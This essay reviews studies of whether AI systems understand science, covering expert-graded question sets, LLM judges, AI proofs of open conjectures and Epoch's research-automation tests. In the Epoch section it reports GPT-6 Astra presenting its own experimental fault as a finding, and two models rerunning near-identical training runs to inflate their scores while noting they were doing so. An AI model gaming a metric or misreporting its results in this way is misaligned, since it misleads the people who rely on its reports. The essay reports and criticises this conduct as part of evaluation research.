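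The contrast is striking, but the comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne had 14 replies from people and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. They had also just explained the ordinary puzzle to these people, who could guess that the apocalypse had been added for a reason. The models' answer is correct for anyone who still wants the car, which is the usual aim of the game. A fairer test would have asked both groups what the contestant should want.

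Collins and Thorne expect models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people have discussed it in print, and they would credit the discussion rather than the model. A model's success on a published puzzle therefore can't count against their view. To test it, an examiner would need puzzles that nobody has discussed. Three models from 2026 have already answered questions about invented laws of mechanics. They got the direction of every change right and the size of most changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail whenever a question is new.

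### Twelve experts question six systems

Specialists can directly examine whether a system can judge what to take seriously in their field. Guo and colleagues did so for high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at far higher temperatures than ordinary superconductors do. The best-known family is the cuprates, which contain copper and oxygen. Physicists discovered the first cuprate superconductor in 1986 and still don't agree on how these materials work.

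Twelve experts wrote 67 questions. To assemble the literature, the researchers took 15 review articles, collected everything those articles cited, and added 28 recent experimental papers. A language model sorted the resulting 3,279 papers by title and abstract, and the researchers used the 1,726 that the model classed as experimental.

ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 answered from their training and a web search. The other two systems worked from the 1,726 papers. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents a user supplies. The researchers built the other to retrieve figures as well as text.

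Nine of the experts marked the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 0 for bad, 1 for acceptable and 2 for good on each of four qualities: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and support from evidence. Two experts also marked the relevance of any images.

NotebookLM scored highest on balance, completeness and evidence, by margins too large to attribute to chance, and was slightly ahead on brevity. Guo and colleagues conclude that access to a curated literature improves answers. The results for their custom system support this conclusion less well. It beat Perplexity and Claude on balance, but did not differ clearly from any of the web-based systems on completeness. On evidence, NotebookLM's lead over the custom system was much clearer than its lead over ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini, which suggests that the custom system scored below those three.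 Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its simple method of finding passages.

Besides the papers, NotebookLM had the advantage of instructions to summarise the major points of view and to prefer experimental results, which is much of what the experts were marking. The blinding was also imperfect. NotebookLM's answers referred to "the provided sources", from which an attentive marker could have worked out what sort of system had written them.

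All six systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer. They did worst on questions where an expert has to connect results that different papers describe in different terms.

### Ten lines of evidence

One question was what evidence there is that cuprates have a quantum critical point. Ordinary phase changes, such as melting, happen as temperature rises. A quantum critical point is where a material would change phase at absolute zero as something else varies. In cuprates, this is the doping, the number of charge carriers that chemists add. Nobody can reach absolute zero, so physicists look for the point's effects at higher temperatures.

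One such effect is in the electrical resistance. In an ordinary metal at low temperature, collisions between electrons add a resistance proportional to the square of the temperature, so halving the temperature cuts it to a quarter. Near a quantum critical point, temperature sets the only energy scale for the fluctuations, and the added resistance can be proportional to the temperature itself, so that halving the temperature only halves the added resistance.

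The experts expected a full answer to mention ten lines of evidence:

- resistance proportional to temperature, down to low temperatures
- a peak in the heat capacity at low temperature
- electrons that behave as if their mass grew without limit, seen in quantum oscillations
- a peak in the Hall number, a measure of charge carriers, when extrapolated to absolute zero
- a change in carrier density from x to 1 + x, where x is the doping
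- responses that depend on frequency only through its ratio to temperature
- a change from broken arcs to a complete surface in the map of electron states
- X-ray measurements of how far various kinds of order extend
- kinks in ultrasound measurements
- a large voltage from a temperature difference at low temperature

NotebookLM's summary made four points. Three were the resistance, the heat capacity and changes in the Hall coefficient, which arguably cover one of the carrier measurements. The other was the slope of the same resistance line, so it was hardly separate evidence. A generous examiner would give the summary three out of ten.

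The missing papers were in its collection, but according to Guo and colleagues, they didn't mention quantum critical points, and the systems found passages mostly by how closely the wording matched the question. A specialist who reads about a kink in an ultrasound measurement knows what it implies about a phase change, even if the paper doesn't say so. Finding these papers is a better test of understanding than most, because a student who had only memorised the definition of a quantum critical point would miss them too.

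Three out of ten may still be a harsh mark. The systems were told to answer concisely but were marked on completeness. The list came from a panel, and the researchers didn't ask a physicist to answer the same question alone, so nobody knows how many of the ten items a single expert would have given.

Other failures fit Collins's concern about what a field takes seriously. When asked about the symmetry of the electron pairs that carry the current, NotebookLM repeated an early proposal about one group of cuprates that later papers in the same collection had overturned. Its answer mentioned contrary evidence but presented the matter as open. Collins made a similar mistake about underground detectors. NotebookLM also credited a result to neutron scattering, which can't measure this symmetry and did not appear in any of its references.

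The systems could not read figures either. One question asked how large the vortices in these materials are. The experts wanted a particular microscope image whose scale bar shows that the disturbed region around a vortex is about 100 ångströms (ten billionths of a metre) across. Neither of the two systems that could show images found it. The custom system chose images largely by their captions, and it couldn't read a quantity from a graph unless the text also gave it.

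These answers date from early December 2024, and the experts marked only the first reply to each question. Several said that later replies in a conversation were better. By the time Guo and colleagues wrote up the study, some had also noticed that newer models handled text better, though they thought the weakness with figures remained.

Nobody appears to have put the 67 questions to the systems of 2026. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest work. It had newer models read nearly 18,000 highly cited papers on superconductivity and score each from 0 to 5 for its support of nine proposed mechanisms. The overall pattern matched what specialists believe, for example in linking magnetic fluctuations with neutron-scattering experiments. It changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions, and somewhat more when they changed the model.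 This is progress on the problem of competing views, but experts had defined the nine mechanisms and supplied 25 worked examples. The models didn't have to decide for themselves which evidence was relevant to which claim, which was the difficulty with the quantum critical point.

### When the question contains part of the answer

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the kind of fusion in which a laser or other driver crushes a capsule of fuel until its nuclei fuse. Specialists at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote 250 questions, nearly all open-ended, and language models judged the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average, 69.2 out of 100, but scored only 58.9 on numerical problems. Across the models tested, the judges found serious physics errors in 58 to 71% of numerical answers. Access to the literature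 raised GPT-5.4's score of 63.2 by about one point at most, but it raised the score of a smaller model, Gemma 4, from 34.7 to about 49.

One of the extra problems shows how an examiner's wording can change what a question tests. A light fluid pushes against a heavier one, as happens when the capsule implodes. Any ripple on the boundary grows, just as water resting on oil would break through it. The ripple starts with an amplitude of 1 micrometre and a wavelength of 100 micrometres, and the candidate must give its amplitude after 1 and 3.3 nanoseconds.

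While the ripple is small, its amplitude η follows a standard formula:

η = η₀ cosh(γt), where γ = √(Agk)

Here η₀ is the starting amplitude, A measures the difference in density (0.5), g is the acceleration (82 micrometres per nanosecond squared), and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. This gives γ = 1.6 per nanosecond, and an amplitude of 2.6 micrometres after 1 nanosecond and 100 micrometres after 3.3 nanoseconds. A specialist would see that the second amplitude can't be right, because the ripple would be as high as it is long and the formula holds only for small ripples.

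One simple correction is to use the formula only until the amplitude reaches a tenth of the wavelength, at 1.86 nanoseconds, and then assume the ripple grows at a steady 16 micrometres per nanosecond. After another 1.44 nanoseconds, the amplitude is 10 + 16 × 1.44, or about 33 micrometres, a third of what the formula predicts.

None of the four best models got the later figure right. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the formula no longer applied, but didn't work out what happens next. Nemotron Ultra used the formula for both times without comment. GPT-5.4 did the same with a plain exponential, which also holds only while the ripple is small.

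The researchers then reworded the problem for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They told it that the growth changes from the formula's hyperbolic cosine to a steady speed, and asked it to work out when this happens. It answered correctly. When given only extra documents to read, it had discussed the formula's limits better than the other models but had not solved the problem.

This is a useful lesson in how to ask for a scientist who wants a result, but the new wording spoils the question for an examiner. The original question was meant to test whether the candidate would notice that the formula fails and choose something better. With the new wording, the candidate only has to join two known kinds of growth, which takes a different skill.

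Oral examiners have long given hints, and they can learn from a candidate's need for hints if they record how much help they gave. In this case, the examiner might first ask the candidate to check the figure for 3.3 nanoseconds, then ask how the amplitude compares with the wavelength, and mention steady growth only if neither prompt helps. Even asking a candidate to check an answer is a hint if the examiner does it only after mistakes, so the examiner has to do it after correct answers too. This kind of help may partly explain the better follow-up replies that experts noticed in Guo and colleagues' study.

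Hints aren't always necessary. In another task, Radha and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol three sources and asked under what conditions a plasma of hydrogen and boron could keep itself burning. Fusion scientists read the answer closely. Without being told to, the model had converted the energies in one source to the frame of reference it needed and pointed out that the electrons would move fast enough for relativity to matter. It accounted for the relativistic effect with only a rough multiplier. This was a single, unscored task, but it comes closer than the 250 questions to how a specialist would examine a colleague.

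### Do graders agree?

If two experts would give the same answer different marks, a score depends on who marked it. Guo and colleagues had each expert mark only some of the questions and don't report how often two experts agreed. That is a serious gap in a study that relies mainly on expert judgement, especially in a field where the experts disagree about the science. Human markers can disagree widely, as Collins's two outside physicists did when one saw a clear difference and the other saw none.

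The figures for model judges are better. In the fusion study, GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Nemotron Ultra marked every valid answer. Pairs of judges agreed on 59.8 to 76.0% of rubric points and on 82.0 to 87.8% of decisions about whether an answer contained a serious error. On one attempt at the ripple problem, Mistral gave full marks, while the other two judges found a serious error and gave 40. Radha and colleagues used the middle score, so the attempt still received 40 despite Mistral's mistake.

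To check the judges against people, the scientists reviewed one answer from each of ten categories, along with all three judges' marks, and agreed with all 30 judgements. Because these cover only ten answers, they are closer to ten independent checks than to thirty, and after ten successes the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26%. The result is also a little suspicious, because a scientist can't strictly agree with all three judges when they disagree with each other. At the reported rates, all three would make the same decision about serious errors on ten answers in a row less than one time in ten. Either the sample was lucky or the scientists were accepting any mark that seemed reasonable. It would have been better for them to mark the answers before seeing the judges' marks.

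Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* that the choice of judge can change which model comes out ahead. GPT-5 marked answers to 300 open-ended questions from a US astronomy olympiad as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked five models' answers to the 204 questions without images. The two judges gave the same mark to 61–88% of answers, depending on the model.

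GPT-5 scored AstroSage 70B, a model trained on astronomy, at 33.3% and the general-purpose GPT-OSS 20B at 32.8%. Claude scored them at 36.3% and 48.8%. The two judges' scores lead to different conclusions about whether special training in astronomy helps, and no astronomer marked the answers to establish which judge was right. Both judges gave the same two models the highest scores, so large differences between models seem reliable. Lama and colleagues recommend looking at several measures rather than one score, and note that EAIRA, a methodology for evaluating scientific AI, does the same.

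Counting the words an answer shares with the reference solution cannot replace a judge. Models with more correct answers tended to match the solutions less closely on one common measure of shared phrases. Two other measures of similarity rose with correctness, but only moderately.

Markers may also respond to how an answer sounds. The mathematics magazine Plus describes an experiment in which the researcher Eriksson added a sentence with a formula to the summary of a research paper. The formula came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. People with degrees in subjects such as the humanities and education rated the summary higher with the formula than without it, but people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Together with Collins's results, this suggests that examiners who know less about a subject are more easily impressed by its trappings.

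Experts are probably also less swayed by length. Guo and colleagues' experts marked brevity separately and complained that NotebookLM sometimes presented too many viewpoints. But they also found the systems' tone authoritative even where the content was slightly wrong, and worried that it would mislead other readers. None of these studies compared experts' marks for plain and polished versions, or short and long versions, of the same content, so they don't show how much style affects an expert's mark.

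### Examiners who know less than the examinee

Judging understanding becomes more difficult if an AI system knows more than anyone available to question it. Collins's social scientists were in that position, and their marks were worthless. Specialists can be in the same position when the subject is just outside their own area. In *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, Cohen (2025) describes taking the 16 history questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI systems. Four of them were about naval battles. Cohen, who has a doctorate in modern history, got one of the 16 right.

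*Measuring ASI*, a February 2026 blog post about artificial superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people), proposes that the machine should write the exam. The questions must be too hard for people to answer, even experts with the best tools, but the machine must have answers that people can easily check. The post's author soon added that the machine must also be able to solve the test without its answer key, because otherwise it could just hide something and ask people to find it.

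Two models that tried did that. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a 20-word sentence and gave as clues its initial letters, its total Scrabble score and the sum of its characters' computer codes. The sentence fits the first two clues, but many others might too, and finding one of those would prove as much as finding Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question about the rule behind a list of ten words, then found while writing the answer key that the rule failed on the first word.

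More promising questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. For example, anyone can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them. Someone other than the machine has to supply the number, since a machine that chose the factors itself would already know them. Success would show great ability at factoring, but that is only a small part of understanding mathematics. Explanations are much harder to verify. If a machine explained the causes of a war in terms that no historian could follow, no simple calculation could show whether the explanation was right.

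In an experimental science, examiners can also ask for a prediction and then do the experiment. Radha and colleagues note that existing fusion facilities could test a model's predictions. A physicist can measure the height of a ripple even if they couldn't have derived it.

Cohen thinks good historians stand out more for their questions than their answers, and cites a book that asks why concert audiences, once rowdy, became silent. Having machines write examinations could test for something like this skill in subjects that people already know. The organisers would give a machine's questions to specialists and outsiders, as Collins did with his eight. If the specialists did much better, this would show that the machine can identify what is difficult in the subject. The questions would have to call for more than obscure facts, such as details of naval battles.

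### What would settle the question

An examiner's mark is useful if it predicts what the candidate can do outside the examination. To test this, researchers would need candidates of widely varying ability: specialists, students, people with interactional expertise like Collins, and a range of AI systems. Specialists would question each candidate by typed message without knowing who or what was answering. An editor would then rewrite the answers to a common style and length, and at least two other specialists would mark them separately. Marking the unedited answers as well would show how much style affected the marks.

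The candidates would also do work that the examiners hadn't seen, such as doing calculations, predicting unpublished measurements, and finding the errors in a flawed paper. With about 30 candidates, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fairly strong relationship (a correlation of 0.5) between the examiners' marks and how well the candidates did this work. Detecting a weaker correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 candidates.

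The most important comparison would be between people and AI systems that received the same marks. If both did equally well at the later work, examiners could trust their judgement of a machine's answers about as much as their judgement of a person's. If the AI systems did much worse, the examiners would be rewarding something that usually accompanies understanding in people but not in machines.

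## Does solving open research problems settle the matter?

A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved research problem, so these problems make especially good open-ended exam questions. In mathematics, the examiner doesn't need to know more than the candidate, because a program such as Lean can check a proof that no person has understood yet.

Feigenbaum expected an "ultraintelligent" computer to be recognizable by results that went beyond what any human had worked out. These results would have to be plausible, rigorous once explained, and either correct or interesting enough to test by experiment. In 2003, he guessed that a computing journal could publish some of them in its hundredth-anniversary issue, around 2053.

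Barman and colleagues proposed a more systematic test. Experts in a field would list counterfactual questions whose answers nobody knows, a machine would answer them, and the experts would mark the answers once discoveries had confirmed or refuted them. Fixing the list in advance would also show which questions the machine got wrong. Companies announce the problems their systems solve, but outsiders rarely learn which other problems the systems attempted.

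A correct answer to an open problem could still be a guess. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a correct conjecture 17 years before anyone proved it. A machine that always agreed with most specialists would probably do well too, so the experts would need to grade its reasons. Failure would show very little, since no one who understands the subject has answered these questions either.

### A proof that experts have worked through

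Aaronson's conjecture, which he posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009, is about quantum computers. An ordinary computer reads its input one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread a single look over many positions. If the input contains a hidden repeating pattern, a quantum computer can find it with exponentially fewer looks. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to know whether the reduction could be as large for a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s.

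They turned this into a question about polynomials. After T looks, a quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with degree d at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. The conjecture was that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance.

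PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives an example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and the same goes for x₂. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. An ordinary computer should therefore read x₄ first, which removes 0.0625 of the total variance of 0.0725, or 86%. It can then keep looking for the next influential bit until the value hardly varies. If the conjecture is true, there is always an influential bit to read until that point, so an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer on most strings, and the number of bits it reads grows only as a fixed power of T.

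In 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture using a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof was verified in Lean. Four specialists, who had proved a special case that August, then worked through the argument. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), Blanc, Docter and colleagues present it in four main steps and relate each one to earlier research. They told PSI that the proof brings several lines of work together "in a rather magical way".

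Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had understood it. A person can evidently know that a theorem is true without understanding why, and a machine that has produced a valid proof could be in the same position.

Blanc and colleagues learned the proof, but it's hard to tell how much the original system taught them. They were already experts, and they used Anthropic's public models to help them understand and explain the argument. It's therefore unclear whether their success meets Krenn and colleagues' condition that a machine can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

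The proof is also evidence about a narrower subject than the headlines suggested, because a mathematician or a machine could have found it without knowing any quantum theory. Aaronson and Ambainis had already shown what a solution would mean for quantum computers, and the remaining problem was about polynomials. According to Aaronson, some people who worked on the conjecture barely cared about quantum computing and just wanted to solve that problem.

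### An answer that many experts didn't expect

A second result is harder to explain as a repetition of expert opinion. Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps by the usual method. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and researchers have been lowering the exponent ever since. They call the lowest possible exponent ω.

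As Aaronson reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), OpenAI's AI system proved in October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4 is possible, and in November that no lower exponent is. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the usual method takes a trillion steps, Strassen's takes about 170 billion, and a method with an exponent of 9/4 would take a billion.

Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2. A system that only repeated what specialists say would have given that answer. The November result also needed a different kind of argument from the October one. Finding one method that achieves an exponent is enough to show that the exponent is possible, but a proof that nothing lower is possible has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of. Aaronson hadn't expected proving any limit above 2 to be much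 easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

Two companies' systems also appear to have reached a third result separately. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day in November. The conjecture compares two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants stay fairly easy to compute as matrices grow, but according to the conjecture, no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix with a number of operations that grows only as a fixed power of n.

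Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit needs at least about n raised to a multiple of (log n)^(1/3) operations. OpenAI's proof gives the same bound with 1/4 in place of 1/3. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n. The difference between them suggests that the proofs differ at least in their details.

The release of both proofs on the same day is only limited evidence against a lucky accident, because the release dates don't show when each system found its proof, and OpenAI may have published because Anthropic had.

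### Research without a proof checker

Most research can't be checked with a tool like Lean, and AI systems do much less well there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch marked the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement.

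In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who understood the experiment would have suspected the limit first. An examiner can learn more from this mistake than from the average score, because the model had all the information it needed to notice the fault.

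In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still met the standard on none of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Some of the marks may reflect Epoch's taste, for example in how much a chart should contain, but the missed findings are harder to explain that way.

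In another experiment, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them for a new way to train language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently to be in the models' training data. This is a practical substitute for an open problem, because the examiner knows that a solution exists and how good it is.

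Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% once the researchers left out improvements that fell outside the task and allowed for slower training. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper also fell short, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work once they knew it.

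Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better. If results vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models wrote in their notes that this would inflate their scores, so it was more a failure of honesty than of understanding.

The lower scores also appear on tasks from other organisations. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) had experts choose research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and break each into the kinds of problem it involves, which produced 1,125 questions. The best models of the time scored 71% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials and 60% in physics, whereas GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond.

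The gap doesn't prove that the models were worse at discovery than at ordinary science. Some questions, such as working out the electronic state of a metal compound from its structure alone, were beyond human experts without special tools. Differences between a single model's scores are more informative. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to synthesise a molecule but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, although a chemist would use both skills in the same project.

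Song and colleagues also let models work on whole projects, in which the models proposed hypotheses, received results from simulations or experiments, and revised their ideas. Models did well on some projects even when they had scored poorly on questions about the projects' parts. The researchers attribute this to guided exploration and luck. These results suggest that a system can make a discovery without the knowledge an examiner would expect it to need, provided it keeps getting outside feedback on its progress.

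### Deep grasp or well-checked search?

The proofs may show that these systems understand their fields deeply. A sceptic can reply that a system with a reliable checker may succeed by proposing many ideas and discarding those that fail, without the judgement that experts call understanding.

Blind search can't explain the proofs. Suppose each step of a proof offers ten sensible moves. A computer that tried a billion billion sequences per second would get through about 2.6 × 10²³ in three days, enough to cover every possible 23-step proof but not every 24-step one. A research proof written out for Lean has far more steps than that. Lean would help little in choosing them, because it rejects only invalid steps, and most valid steps lead nowhere. Some part of the system must have been very good at recognising promising ideas, and we would count that ability as part of a mathematician's understanding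 of the subject.

The sceptic has a stronger case for a more modest claim, that the system has good ideas but needs the checker to find out which ones work. This fits the contrast between the proofs and Epoch's tasks. A model that prefers its own output to better human work is a poor judge of that output, but this hardly matters in mathematics, because Lean checks the proofs. In the training experiment, the models' measure of success was noisy and repeated runs exploited the noise, whereas repeated attempts cannot get a false proof past Lean.

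But these results are hard to compare directly. The model that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was not public, and Aaronson doesn't know how much of the work PSI's surrounding software did. Epoch tested other models, with less computing power than a company might use on a famous problem. People's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician might design a poor experiment or a cluttered chart, but that wouldn't show a failure to understand mathematics. Epoch's results are therefore good evidence against a general grasp of research, but weak evidence against a grasp of polynomials.

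The agreement between two companies' systems doesn't settle the matter either. Song and colleagues found that leading models from different companies tended to succeed and fail at the same things, and often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. They suggest that similar training data is the cause. If so, it could also lead two models to the same good idea.

### Questioning a system about its own proof

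An oral examination would distinguish between these explanations better than proving another famous theorem would. Doctoral students have to defend a thesis after their examiners have read it, partly because a correct thesis doesn't show how well its author understands it. The same kind of examination would work well for a system that has just proved something new, since nobody has published answers to questions about its proof.

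For example, the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem applies only to polynomials whose values stay between 0 and 1, and an examiner could ask what happens without that condition. The sum of n random bits divided by √n breaks the condition because it can reach √n. It has degree 1, and its variance is always 1/4. Flipping a bit changes its value by 1/√n, so each bit has an influence of 1/n. With enough bits, that influence falls below any fixed positive limit, and the theorem's conclusion fails.

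A model might know that example from the literature, so the examiner should also ask which step of the new proof uses the condition, and what would still hold if the values could go as high as 2. The theorem would survive with a smaller constant, because halving the polynomial brings it back into range and divides its variance and influences by four. A system that had found the proof by trying whatever Lean would accept might struggle to explain which steps were essential.

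Researchers could also test a model without the checker, by giving it 40 of its own proof attempts, half sound and half with a subtle error, and asking which ones Lean would accept. Someone guessing would get 27 or more right about 2% of the time. A model that did much better would have some of the judgement that the sceptic credits to Lean. The attempts should come from earlier runs, with any record of Lean's result removed so the model can't look it up.

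The hardest thing to test is whether a system knows which questions are worth answering. Aaronson and Ambainis saw that a statement about polynomials would settle a question about quantum computers, and other researchers spent years working on that statement. To test this ability, specialists could compare new conjectures from AI systems and people without knowing the source of each, and record which ones they would want to work on. A few years later, they could check which conjectures had led to anything.
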